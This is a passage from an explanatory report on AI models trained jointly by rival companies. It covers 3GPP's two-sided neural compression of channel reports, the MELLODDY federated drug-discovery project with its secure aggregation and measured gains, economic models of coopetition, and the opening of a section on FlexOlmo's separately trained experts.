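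A typical dataset is about 225 megabytes, according to a paper that LG Electronics submitted to 3GPP. 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 10.1* (2025) sets out how companies will organise it. They group the antenna settings by antenna layout and number of layers, with the strongest layer first. Each group comes with one or more sets of encoder outputs, one for each size of report. Other fields give the number of samples, the sub-band width and other radio settings. The supplier may include its own codebook for rounding the outputs; otherwise, the companies use a standard one.

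The dataset reveals the channel samples and the supplier's code over the range of channels it covers. If the supplier collected the samples from real networks, they may contain information about its customers' sites. However, the supplier can use any encoder architecture to produce the examples and need not send the encoder.

The phone maker probably bears more of the running costs than the supplier, as in option 3a-1. It has to fit its encoder to every supplier's code, and losses were very large in the earlier simulations when one encoder had to work with several decoders without special handling. In practice, the phone maker would need several encoders, or one encoder with an adjustable part for each supplier.

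The exchange also involves the mobile operator. Under the plans 3GPP's network groups are studying, the data would go from the base station through the operator's management system or core network to the phone maker's training server. According to the LG Electronics paper, T-Mobile and other companies wanted the network to control when transfers happen and to give them lower priority than customers' traffic.

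### Commercial interests in the October 2025 discussions

The choice between these routes affects who does the work. The finer technical details also affect companies differently, as a RAN1 summary from October 2025 shows.

Companies disagreed on whether the datasets in option 4-1 should contain the encoder's output before or after quantization, the rounding step. 3GPP counted 15 companies in favour of before, including Nokia, Qualcomm, Huawei, Apple and MediaTek, and 12 in favour of after, including Ericsson, Samsung, Google, OPPO and ZTE.

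The codebook that RAN4 later adopted for the reference model uses two bits for each number, which allows four values: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.74 both round to 0.625. A phone maker that receives the rounded dataset can't tell them apart, which may be why unrounded numbers gave smaller losses in the earlier simulations with different architectures. But an output of 64 numbers needs 2,048 bits at full precision, compared with 128 bits after rounding.

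The stated arguments were about accuracy and data volume. A supplier might also have a commercial reason to oppose unrounded numbers, because they describe its encoder more precisely. The vote doesn't fully fit that explanation, since Nokia and Huawei supported unrounded numbers while several phone makers opposed them. The moderator, who worked for Apple, proposed the majority's choice.

The companies also disagreed about which measures the supplier should use to state the accuracy that the phone maker needs to reach. Twelve wanted both NMSE and SGCS (the accuracy score that Nokia and Qualcomm used), six wanted only SGCS, and three wanted only NMSE. SGCS suits a phone maker that trains its encoder against an imitation decoder, and NMSE suits one that trains its encoder directly on the examples. A standard with only one measure would make one of these methods awkward, which helps explain why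 most of the companies wanted both.

The most obvious conflict over secrecy concerned the structure of the supplier's encoder. A transformer first divides its input into pieces, such as one for each sub-band or one for each antenna. Eight companies, including Apple, Qualcomm and Samsung, wanted the supplier to disclose how its encoder does this, because a phone encoder that divides its input in the same way may learn the code more easily. ZTE objected to this disclosure in particular, while Huawei, Ericsson and Panasonic had broader objections. Three of these four sell network equipment, so the dataset would come from their encoders.

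The moderator put forward three possible solutions for further study. The supplier could disclose the choice without giving away proprietary information, everyone could assume the same choice as in the reference encoder, or 3GPP could standardize it. The last two would avoid disclosure but would make the suppliers' encoders more alike.

### Pairing IDs

3GPP uses a pairing ID to check whether a phone's half of the model is compatible with the base station's. The ID is a number that refers to the dataset, parameters or reference model that both companies trained with. In February 2026, RAN1 agreed that under Direction C it refers to a published reference model (3GPP, *Session Notes of AI 9.1*, 2026).

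In October 2025, ten companies and research organisations wanted each pairing ID to be unique within one operator's network. MediaTek, which sells phone chips around the world, wanted the IDs to be unique globally. Qualcomm preferred to let the operators decide, and Lenovo proposed IDs that are unique only within the area of the network node that handles the exchange. The moderator pointed out that an operator's ID and a pairing ID together are already unique worldwide. But a chip maker can't learn from this combination whether two operators with different IDs use the same decoder. A chip maker that can't find this out may train and store the same encoder twice.

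Updates raise a similar problem. A supplier might add samples from new sites and retrain its decoder. If the new decoder still works with existing phones, the supplier could keep the old ID, add a version tag, or issue a new ID with a list of compatible IDs. If it doesn't, the supplier has to issue a new ID, and phones without a matching encoder cannot use neural compression until their makers train and distribute one. A network supplier can therefore create work for every phone maker by changing its decoder, though the ID at least makes this visible.

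### Testing a phone without the supplier's decoder

A phone maker must show that a phone meets the standard before selling it. Most functions are easy to test, because a tester can simulate a base station that follows the published rules. But in neural compression, the result depends on a decoder that the network supplier keeps secret. RAN4 is therefore specifying a test decoder, which will be the same as the reference decoder in Direction C. The test equipment will send signals to the phone, decode the phone's reports with the test decoder and check whether the results are accurate enough.

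At the May 2026 meeting, the test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz said that it wanted to reuse its existing 5G equipment and needed a decoder of modest size with acceptable delays. Keysight, which also makes test equipment, warned that a more complex decoder would take longer to run. Different testers might also get different results, because small differences in how they round the decoder's parameters could affect borderline phones. RAN4 decided to check whether it needed to specify the rounded values.

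The tests will probably miss some of the harder cases. The test decoder will handle four layers, but RAN4 plans to set performance requirements for only two. Nokia and Qualcomm found their largest losses in the weakest of four layers. A phone encoder may also work well in one simulated environment and badly elsewhere. One August 2025 proposal to 3GPP was to vary the type of site, the mix of indoor and outdoor phones, the frequency and the antenna arrangement.

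Options 3a-1 and 4-1 are also limited because an encoder that a phone maker trains for one supplier's code may not work with the test decoder, which uses the reference code. The phone maker could show that its training method works by applying it to the reference model, but it would still have to check each supplier's version separately.

Rohde & Schwarz and Qualcomm demonstrated something close to Direction C at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in 2025, as Global Certification Forum's *The AI-RAN Revolution* describes. Qualcomm trained the encoder, Rohde & Schwarz separately trained the tester's decoder, and specified reference models kept the two compatible. According to the website Temcom, download speeds were 51% higher than with a conventional report. The conventional report used one beam setting for the whole band, so the caution about Nokia and Qualcomm's speeds applies here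 too. The test shows that two companies can match their models through a shared reference, but RAN4 was still designing the official reference more than a year later.

### Monitoring and fallback

A model that passed its tests can still perform badly in service, for example in a building unlike any in the training data. The network can check by asking the phone to send the correct antenna settings in detail along with the compressed version. It runs the compressed version through its decoder and compares the result with the correct settings. But these detailed reports use the radio capacity that compression was supposed to save.

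In February 2026, seven companies wanted to prioritise this kind of monitoring or postpone monitoring by the phone, according to 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026). They included Ericsson and ZTE, but also Qualcomm and MediaTek, whose chips would have to do any monitoring on the phone. OPPO wanted to prioritise monitoring by the phone, arguing that phones could report problems when they detected them, so the network would need fewer detailed reports.

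A phone can estimate its own accuracy with a proxy decoder, or with a much smaller model that predicts the accuracy score directly. Huawei, CATT and China Mobile had doubts about these methods, and Fujitsu didn't want to support them unless someone could verify the monitoring model. The moderator, from Qualcomm, suggested studying a compromise. The phone would report its estimates, and the network would occasionally check them against its own calculations and switch off the phone's monitoring if the estimates were biased.

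If accuracy stays low, the network can switch to another model or fall back to a conventional report. Apple proposed letting the phone request the fallback, much as it already does when it loses a beam. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* shows why the decision can be difficult, using a simulation in which a phone moved from an area with low base station antennas to one with high antennas. Switching to a model trained for the new area improved the accuracy score by about 10%, but the score could rise after the move even with the old model, because the new channels were simpler. A network that switched models only when the score fell would then have kept the old model.

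### Tracing a fault when each company sees only half

The phone cannot see the decoder's output, so it doesn't know which beam the base station will use. This affects ordinary operation as well as fault finding, because the phone also advises the base station how fast to send data, and the right speed depends on the beam. The US company Futurewei warned in the February discussions that this advice could be badly wrong, by an amount that varies between reports. Transmissions fail if the advised speed is too high, and capacity is wasted if it is too low. Letting the phone run the real decoder would help, but InterDigital, a wireless research company, pointed out that this could expose proprietary models and make the phone much more complex.

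The network can measure the error of the whole system if the phone sends it pairs of correct settings and compressed outputs. Many companies supported reporting such pairs, partly because the network may not have stored the outputs it received earlier. But a large error doesn't show which half of the system caused it.

With a published reference model, the companies could narrow it down by testing each half against the reference. The phone maker trained its encoder to work with the reference decoder, and the supplier trained its decoder to work with the reference encoder, so both combinations should work. For the same channel samples, the results would suggest the following:

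| Phone's encoder with reference decoder | Reference encoder with supplier's decoder | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | The phone's encoder |
| Good | Poor | The supplier's decoder |
| Good | Good | The two products don't fit each other, although each fits the reference |
| Poor | Poor | Unusual radio conditions, or faults in both halves |

In the third case, each company could show that its product worked with the reference, and it would still be unclear who was responsible. The procedure also relies on accurate channel measurements from the phone. If those are wrong, the phone's encoder may appear good even though the phone gets a bad beam.

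Under options 3a-1 and 4-1, the companies would need to do more by agreement. The supplier has the encoder it used to create the parameters or dataset, and the phone maker may have trained an imitation of the supplier's decoder. Lenovo argued that this imitation matches the real decoder well enough to help find the cause of a fault, but the phone maker cannot inspect the real decoder to check this.

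### Whether a fixed reference model slows progress

*AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* raises two objections to standard reference models. A fixed model limits how far companies can adapt to particular environments, although adaptability is one of the main advantages of neural networks. It may also delay new architectures, because vendors could not use them until 3GPP updated the reference model.

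The second objection seems too strong. Direction C fixes the reference model, but companies can use any design for their own halves that works with it. Nokia's transformer decoder lost almost no accuracy when paired with Qualcomm's convolutional encoder. The same paper recommends testing candidate reference models with partners of different architectures, which would make it easier for companies to introduce new architectures.

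A reference model fixes the code, so a new encoder that described the channel better with a different code wouldn't work with decoders trained for the old reference. 3GPP could publish a second reference with its own pairing ID, but its releases are usually a year and a half to two years apart, and operators would then have to update their base stations. Improvements that need both the encoder and the decoder to change would therefore be delayed. Companies can introduce other improvements, such as a faster encoder with the same output, whenever they want.

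The objection about adaptation is harder to judge. Options 3a-1 and 4-1 partly address it, because a supplier can train on data from its own sites and send phone makers new parameters or examples. Phone makers then have to do more training and store more models. Adaptation may also matter less than it seems, since Nokia and Qualcomm gained less than 1% in download speed by adding data from an unfamiliar indoor site. But that result comes from only one site, and their general model was trained on real measurements, while 3GPP's reference model will be trained on simulations.

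### What other AI standards settle

Other standards for connecting AI systems solve easier or different problems. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is a file format that lets one program run a model built in another, and Rohde & Schwarz's tester uses it to load decoders. An ONNX file normally contains the model's architecture and parameters, so it only helps companies that are willing to reveal their models. IEEE 3652.1, a guide from 2020, defines the types of federated learning and the roles of the participants, and gives advice on privacy and evaluation, but it doesn't supply a common model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets AI agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Both work with finished models that exchange text or labelled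 data, which a newly connected system can usually interpret without further training. An encoder's output, by contrast, is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning, so two products can follow the same message format and still fail to work together. 3GPP therefore has to standardise part of the training as well as the message.

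## MELLODDY: ten drug companies training one network

In MELLODDY, ten competing drug companies agreed on one network design but kept their data secret, unlike Nokia and Qualcomm, which exchanged data and kept the designs of their models secret.

MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery) ran from June 2019 to May 2022. Owkin, a French AI company, coordinated the project and was one of its seven technical partners. Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) lists the ten drug companies as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck KGaA and Novartis.

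Drug companies run assays on a molecule long before they test it in people. Each assay is a laboratory test that measures one thing, such as whether the molecule blocks a certain protein or how quickly liver cells break it down. A model that predicts the results lets chemists drop poor candidates before making them. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ten companies together had more than 2.6 billion results for over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. Patents did not yet protect most of this data, so the companies treated it as trade secrets (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*).

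Even in this collection, about 99.7% of the possible pairs of molecule and assay had no result, according to *Paper comment*, a blog post by someone who took part in the project's earliest discussions. Most of the results came from quick screens that test each molecule at a single concentration. The main assays, which use several concentrations, supplied about 100 million results.

### A shared trunk and private heads

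Each company first turned its molecules into fingerprints, which are lists of about 32,000 zeros and ones. Each position stands for certain small chemical structures, and a 1 means that the molecule contains one of them. The model then works in two steps:

h = σ(W₀x)

predictions = Wₙh

Here x is the fingerprint and W₀ holds the parameters of the trunk, the part that all ten companies train together. σ is a fixed function with no parameters. The result, h, is a list of numbers that describes the molecule. Wₙ is the head, which turns h into predictions for one company's assays. Each company trains its own head and never sends it to anyone.

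Without private heads, the companies would have needed a common list of outputs, which would have shown each of them what its rivals were measuring. The companies also removed assay names before loading their data onto the platform, which identified each assay only by a column number.

With separate heads, the companies also did not have to reconcile their assays. Two companies may study the same protein with different laboratory methods, so their results should not be pooled as if they measured the same thing. In MELLODDY each assay remained its own task, and only the trunk learned from all of them. This can work because the same chemistry matters in many tests. For example, a group of atoms that makes a molecule greasy affects how well it dissolves in any company's laboratory. Companies that bought the same commercial safety tests from outside laboratories could also train a shared head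 for them.

Fair testing was harder than usual because the companies could not compare their collections. If one company trains on a molecule almost identical to one in another's test set, the joint model will look better than it is. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarity between two companies' molecules is sensitive information. Instead of comparing molecules, each company can apply the same fixed rule to its own, such as one based on core structure, so that molecules with the same core go into the same group at every company. MELLODDY split its data by core structure or by clusters of similar molecules, which *Paper comment* calls a very conservative test.

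### How secure aggregation hides each company's update

The companies combined their gradients after every small batch of molecules. This required more communication than federated averaging but avoided a possible loss of accuracy.

If no molecule in a batch contains any of the structures at position 500 of the fingerprint, the gradient from that batch is zero for every trunk parameter attached to that position. The non-zero entries therefore show which structures are present. Oldenhof and colleagues cite tests in which an attacker with one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's training data. The attacker must already have a molecule in mind, but learning that a rival is working on it could reveal the rival's business strategy.

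MELLODDY used secure aggregation so that the central server never saw a single company's update. Suppose three firms have gradients of 4, −1 and 3 for one trunk parameter. Each pair of firms agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One firm in the pair adds it and the other subtracts it. A and B choose 50, A and C choose 20, and B and C choose 70:

| Firm | Gradient | Masks | Number sent to the server |
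|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | −1 | − 50 + 70 | 19 |
| C | 3 | − 20 − 70 | −87 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the right sum without any firm's gradient being revealed to it. Real systems choose masks from a very large range and let the totals wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

The drug companies did not want the server to see the sum either, so each added one more mask, which they all shared but kept from the server. If this mask is 100, the three firms send 174, 119 and 13. The server returns their total, 306, and each firm subtracts 3 × 100 to get the sum, 6.

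Adding a random number to every gradient value in every round takes time and bandwidth. To reduce both, the companies used a common secret seed so that they all picked the same random subset of parameters in each round, and they sent gradients only for that subset.

Secure aggregation protects a company only by mixing its contribution with the others'. In the example, B and C could pool what they know and calculate A's gradient as 6 − (−1) − 3 = 4. With ten companies, nine would have to collude. Departures are a more practical problem. If a molecule affects the joint model only while a certain company is taking part, it probably belongs to that company. MELLODDY therefore required every company to stay connected throughout, and dropped the part of the usual method that lets a round finish without a missing participant. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could also require companies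 to join or leave in groups.

### What the audit covered and what can still leak

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole platform. Each company's own security experts then went through the findings and the code, and all ten signed off. After that, at least three companies had to review any change to the code before it went live.

An audit of this kind checks that the software works as designed. It can't establish how much a participant could infer from the results, so the project also tested attacks on the model itself. A company could still discover that a member of the group had trained on a particular molecule, but not which one. Oldenhof and colleagues considered the remaining risk acceptable. They rejected differential privacy, which adds noise to training and gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it made the models too inaccurate.

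The analysis also assumed that every company would follow the rules. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real incentive to tamper with its data, because this could harm its own model more than its rivals' models. That seems reasonable for a company that wants a good model, but less convincing for one that would gain from a rival's failure, especially as secure aggregation hides poisoned contributions along with honest ones.

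Finished models can also reveal their training data. In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) tried to identify training molecules from a model's outputs alone. The team included two people who had worked on MELLODDY. In one typical test, a model had learned from 859 molecules to predict which substances pass from the blood into the brain. A single attack identified 23 of them without a false alarm, compared with two by chance, and a combination of two attacks identified 53.

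Models trained on more molecules leaked a smaller share of them, which is reassuring for a trunk trained on millions. But molecules in the rarer class were most at risk. In two datasets where only about one molecule in 20 was active, the attacks found active molecules up to 20 times as often as the average molecule. Rare active molecules are often the valuable ones, so a low average leakage rate may be misleading. MELLODDY's companies limited this risk by keeping their complete models private, although each had a copy of the trunk.

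### How much the models improved

All ten companies got better models. Across all of them, the typical gain was 4% for models that classify molecules as active or inactive and 2% for models that estimate how active a molecule is. These percentages are easy to misread, because they measure how much of the distance to a perfect model the joint training covered:

gain = (joint score − own score) / (1 − own score)

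The score for classification, AUC-PR, is high if the model finds most of the active molecules without flagging many inactive ones. A perfect model scores 1. According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Joint training closes 4% of the gap to a perfect score, which raises a model from 0.70 to 0.712. For estimates of activity, the score was R², the share of the variation in the results that the model explains. The companies' own models scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Here joint training closes 2% of the gap, which raises a model from 0.35 to 0.363.

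These improvements are small. *Paper comment* gives the highest averages as 12.5% and 4.8%, and even 12.5% would raise the first model's score only to about 0.74.

Heyndrickx and colleagues report markedly higher gains for assays of pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug) and for panels of safety tests. Many companies run similar tests of this kind, whatever disease they are working on. In Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, AstraZeneca's former lead on the project concludes that how well the companies' data complement one another matters more than the volume. The former lead now works for a company that sells federated learning, but the results by type of assay support the conclusion. More data still helped, with diminishing returns.

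*Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, a set of MELLODDY slides from the project's second year, gives a modest target of a 1% improvement in AUC-PR and reports an average improvement of 1.63% for pharmacokinetic assays. The 1.63% appears to be the simple difference between the two scores, so a score of 0.70 would rise to about 0.716.

The companies also measured how often a model could make a confident prediction about an unfamiliar molecule. At a chosen confidence level, for example 95%, the model either predicts "active" or "inactive" or gives no definite answer. The share of molecules that get a definite prediction is called the model's conformal efficiency. It can be calculated without knowing the right answers, which is a big advantage here because a company can't see its rivals' answers. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting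 federated learning* reports a median increase of 5.5% partway through the project. Oldenhof and colleagues put the final gain at 10%, and the cancer review puts it at 12%.

*Paper comment* points out that 5.5% of a million molecules is 55,000, enough to matter to a chemist choosing what to make. But most of the additional predictions were that a molecule would be inactive, and the companies calculated the 5.5% figure from small samples. The method also assumes that new molecules come from the same range as those used to calibrate it, which is doubtful for the unfamiliar ones that interest the companies most.

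Some companies gained more than others. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out", said Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). He said companies that put in little got more. Oldenhof and colleagues show the spread of the ten results without naming the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim against what each company contributed.

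### Whether the gains justified the cost

The project cost €18.4 million, of which the EU paid up to €8 million, or 43%, according to the data sheet in Opendata, web and dolomites' *MELLODDY*. If the drug companies paid nearly all of the remaining €10.4 million or so, each contributed roughly €1 million over three years. Computing was a small part of the cost. In the final year, the companies ran 219 training and evaluation plans for $1.19 million.

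Much of the effort went into coordination. Only a company's own staff could access its part of the system, so when something broke there, the engineers who had written the software had to give advice without seeing the problem. A mistake by one company could mean extra work for all the others. A typical training run of 20 passes through the data took between 1.5 and 11 days, judging by the times Oldenhof and colleagues report.

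CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report to the EU, puts the average cost of bringing one drug to market at €1.9 billion. MELLODDY cost about 1% of that in total, so it would pay for itself if better predictions saved each company even a small amount of laboratory work. But the published gains are in prediction scores, which don't show how many experiments the companies avoided or whether anyone found a better drug.

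The project was probably worth its cost as an experiment, particularly since public money covered nearly half of it. A company with a very large collection has a weak case for repeating it on the same terms, because the company would gain perhaps a hundredth of a point in accuracy and its smaller rivals would gain more. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who took part, told Amsen that it may be better to generate new data together and publish it than to do "more complex federated learning".

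### What followed

CORDIS expected the partners to launch a paid service in 2023. The best-documented successors have other operators and are more selective about their data.

The most ambitious one involves OpenFold3, an open model from Columbia University that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, including how a small molecule fits into one. Public databases contain few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, while drug companies have many. In March 2025 the German company Apheris announced that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would train OpenFold3 further on their private structures, in an industry-funded initiative (Apheris' *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025)). Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them. The five finished the training in less than ten weeks, and Apheris reports that the result beat every public model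 tested and any version trained on one company's data alone. The companies all wanted the same kind of prediction, so they needed private heads less than MELLODDY's companies, which wanted to conceal what they were measuring.

Apheris also runs a network for pharmacokinetics and toxicity, where MELLODDY's gains were largest. The network has about 960,000 measurements from 710 assays, a tiny fraction of MELLODDY's total. As in MELLODDY, the members train a common trunk, but they start from a model already trained on public data and send updated parameters instead of gradients. The model represents a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and models of this type leaked the least in Krüger and colleagues' tests. Apheris' *ADMET models you can trust on novel chemistry* reports a positive median improvement for all five members and puts the improvement at up to 25% of the remaining gap. The 25%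 is a best case from the company selling the service, so it isn't comparable with MELLODDY's typical 4%.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives smaller companies access to Lilly's models, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. Five other companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and similar drugs in a project called FAITE.

None of these projects can help where the whole industry lacks data. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) gives as examples how drugs behave in living animals and how well they work in patients. Some companies have therefore also joined projects that produce public data. One of these, Ligand-AI, led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules.

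### When joint training pays rivals

A better model is worth less to a company if its rival gets it too. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this with two firms that sell competing products. The firms can each train alone on their own data or, if both agree, train together and both use the result. They then decide how much data to contribute before setting their prices.

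The quality V of a firm's product is its starting quality plus an improvement that depends on the amount of training data. More data always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. A number γ, between 0 and 1, describes how close the products are. At 0 customers don't regard them as alternatives at all, and at 1 they regard them as interchangeable. When both firms choose their best prices, firm 1 earns

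profit₁ = [(2 − γ²)V₁ − γV₂]² / [(1 − γ²)(4 − γ²)²]

and firm 2's profit has the same form with V₁ and V₂ exchanged. A firm's profit rises with its own quality and falls with its rival's.

For example, let both products start with a quality of 10, and let the improvement be the square root of the amount of data. The larger firm has 16 units of data and the smaller has 9. Alone, they reach 10 + 4 = 14 and 10 + 3 = 13. Together they have 25 units, so both reach 15. The joint model improves the larger firm's product by 1 and the smaller firm's by 2. The profits are:

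| Closeness of the products (γ) | Larger firm, alone → together | Smaller firm, alone → together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.7 → 33.3 | 23.5 → 33.3 | Both want to join |
| 0.8 | 18.4 → 17.4 | 10.3 → 17.4 | The larger firm refuses unless the smaller one pays it |
| 0.95 | 9.7 → 5.2 | 1.0 → 5.2 | The larger firm refuses, and the smaller one can't afford to change its mind |

In the second row, the larger firm loses 1.0 and the smaller gains 7.0, so both are better off if the smaller firm pays the larger one an amount between those figures. In the third row, the smaller firm gains 4.2 but the larger one loses 4.5, so no payment can leave both better off. The products in that row are so similar that the larger firm profits mainly from its lead in quality, which joint training removes.

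In general, the larger firm joins without a payment if

(smaller firm's improvement) / (larger firm's improvement) < (2 − γ²) / γ

In the example, the left side is 2, so the larger firm joins as long as γ is below about 0.73. If the smaller firm had only one unit of data, the joint quality would be about 14.12. The larger firm's product would improve by 0.12 and the smaller firm's by 3.12, so the larger firm would join only if γ were below about 0.08. The condition doesn't include starting quality, and the firm with less data gains more from joining even if its product is much better.

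Meng and colleagues call the firm with less data the free rider, although in their model both firms contribute all their data once they agree to join. An additional unit of data improves both products equally. A firm gains more from the higher price and larger market than it loses by helping its rival, and customers benefit too.

This result assumes that contributing data takes no effort, reveals nothing and always helps. In practice, a firm has to clean its data and may worry about leaks, so it has reasons to hold back its best results. Secure aggregation makes such withholding hard to detect.

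Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also consider the order in which firms enter the market. An established firm first sells a service based on its own model. A newcomer then enters, the two decide whether to train together, and both set new prices. Each customer buys at most once, choosing the service with the best combination of quality, price and fit with personal needs. The firms collaborate only if both would earn more. Huang and colleagues proved that the firms may refuse even when joint training would improve both models, because each would face a stronger competitor.

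They then trained models on public image collections and used each model's accuracy as the quality of the service. On everyday pictures in ten categories, when the two firms' data were very different, their own models were right 39% and 48% of the time and the joint model 57%, and the simulated firms collaborated. On images of skin disease, joint training raised accuracy from 76% and 77% to 80.5%, and the firms refused to collaborate.

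The second result may be too pessimistic, since it treats every percentage point of accuracy as equally valuable. The joint model would cut the established firm's errors by more than a sixth, and patients might pay well for that. In some simulations, the established firm also sets its first price so high that nobody buys, in order to sell the joint model to everyone later. Few real companies could afford to wait like that.

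### Do the models fit MELLODDY?

MELLODDY matches the first model in two ways. If Buchanan is right, small contributors gained more than large ones. The companies also contributed what CORDIS describes as the "better part" of their accumulated discovery data.

But the second model, taken at face value, would have predicted that nobody would join. MELLODDY raised a typical score by about 0.01, while the simulated firms turned down an improvement of four percentage points. The likely explanation is that drug companies sell drugs rather than predictions. Their drugs are often for different diseases and under patents, so a rival that gets slightly better at predicting liver toxicity takes few customers away. In the first model's terms, γ was low. The gains were also largest in pharmacokinetics and safety, where companies have less to lose by helping one another than they do in the search for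 new targets.

Both models also leave out the cost of setting up joint training. Public money paid for 43% of MELLODDY, so the project isn't evidence that rivals would have built the platform entirely with their own money. Meng and colleagues describe a subsidy in which the firm that gains more pays the firm that gains less. The EU's money instead reduced the cost of the whole project, without correcting the imbalance between large and small contributors. The OpenFold3 initiative is better evidence of what companies will pay for themselves, though its participants started with a free model and a method that MELLODDY had already tested.

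Paying companies according to their contribution would address the imbalance. The standard method is the Shapley value, which averages how much a company adds over every order in which the companies could have joined. In the example above, the larger firm adds an improvement of 4 if it comes first and 5 − 3 = 2 if it comes second, an average of 3. The smaller firm adds 3 or 1, an average of 2. The larger firm would therefore get 60% of the joint model's value and the smaller firm 40%.

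For ten companies, an exact calculation would require a separate model for each of the 1,023 possible groups. It would also undermine secure aggregation, because comparing models trained with and without a company's data can reveal what that company contributed. Researchers have proposed approximations in which the companies calculate their own scores, but then someone has to check that they do so honestly. TuneLab uses a simpler method, which is to interview applicants. According to Amsen, it had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 by April 2026.

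### Who runs the central server

Secure aggregation reduces what the central server's operator can see, but the operator may still decide who joins, which software runs and when a new model is ready. The drug companies have tried several arrangements.

Each drug company in MELLODDY controlled its own account. Owkin managed the account that combined the updates, and another technical company, Kubermatic, managed the account for shared services such as security keys and cost reports. At least three companies had to review every change to the code, so Owkin could not alter the system on its own. The platform could also keep its record of tasks and permissions on a distributed ledger, a database that several organisations hold jointly, so no single organisation has to be trusted with it.

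Owkin had its own interests in the project. *We are Owkin* (Galtier, 2022) lists what the company gained, including proof that its technology worked at scale and a larger network of potential customers. Owkin also describes itself as a biotech company. This is a reason for the participants to want control over the code, though it isn't necessarily a conflict.

Lilly runs TuneLab and competes with its participants. It chooses who takes part, provides the models and benefits from the training. This resembles the arrangement Duan criticised, in which data owners work mainly for the benefit of whoever runs the server, although here they receive access to models that few of them could build. A small company with little data may find this worthwhile, but another company of Lilly's size would be harder to persuade.

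Apheris doesn't develop drugs, and the members of its pharmacokinetics network jointly own the resulting models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the members rely on Apheris alone for the platform, and much of the published evidence that the method works also comes from Apheris.

Responsibility for errors is clearer here than in mobile networks, because each company holds a complete model, tests it on its own assays and decides whether to act on its predictions. But if the fault lies in the trunk, neither the company nor the operator can trace it to the data that caused it, because the system is designed to prevent anyone from seeing a single company's update.

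## FlexOlmo and Unextractable Protocol Models: language models built by several owners

A drug company that left MELLODDY could not take its contribution out of the shared trunk, because training had mixed it with everyone else's. FlexOlmo, a language model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in July 2025, keeps each owner's contribution in a separate part that the operator can remove. Unextractable Protocol Models, a method that the company Pluralis Research published in May 2026, aims to prevent someone who helps train a model from leaving with a copy of it.

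### How FlexOlmo fits separately trained experts together

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the router and all the experts together on all the data.

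Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found that experts trained apart drift too far from one another to combine well. They therefore started every owner from the same public model, which had seven billion parameters and had learned from a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then works alone:

1. The owner copies the public model's feed-forward networks, so that each layer has two identical experts, one public and one private.
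2. It freezes the public expert and the attention parts, which means that training no longer changes them.
3. It trains the private expert, and that expert's part of the router, on its own data.
4. It sends the expert and its part of the router to whoever assembles the combined model, and keeps the data.

Every private expert is trained with the same frozen public model. It learns to take its input from that model's attention layers and to add to the output of the model's public expert, so the private experts work together even though nobody trained them together. In a test with four experts, the average score was 46.7. Without training against the frozen model, it fell to 38.8, only slightly better than the public model's 36.9.

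The router gives each expert a score for each token:

score = r · x + b

Here x is the token's list of numbers, r is the expert's list of the same length, and b is a small negative number for private experts and zero for the public one. Each owner's r starts as an average of numerical summaries of its documents, so an expert trained on mathematics scores highly on mathematical text. Suppose x is (1, 2). The public expert has r = (1, 1) and scores 3. A maths expert with r = (0, 2) and b = −0.5 scores 3.5, and a code expert with r = (2, 0) and the same b scores 1.5. If the router can select two experts, it uses the maths and public experts and gives the maths expert more weight.

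During training, each owner compares its expert with the public one but never with other owners' experts. The negative b makes up for this gap, so the router should choose a private expert only when it is clearly more relevant. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that these separately trained routers still fall short when a model has to handle all the subjects together, and suggests this is partly because the public expert's part of the router never trains on public data.

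FlexOlmo has an optional remedy in which each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the operator trains the router on them. This raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8. *MetaMoE* (2026) bases its whole method of joining experts on such stand-in data. However, the choice of stand-ins gives competitors a hint about what the private data contain.

### What FlexOlmo gains, and what a withdrawal costs

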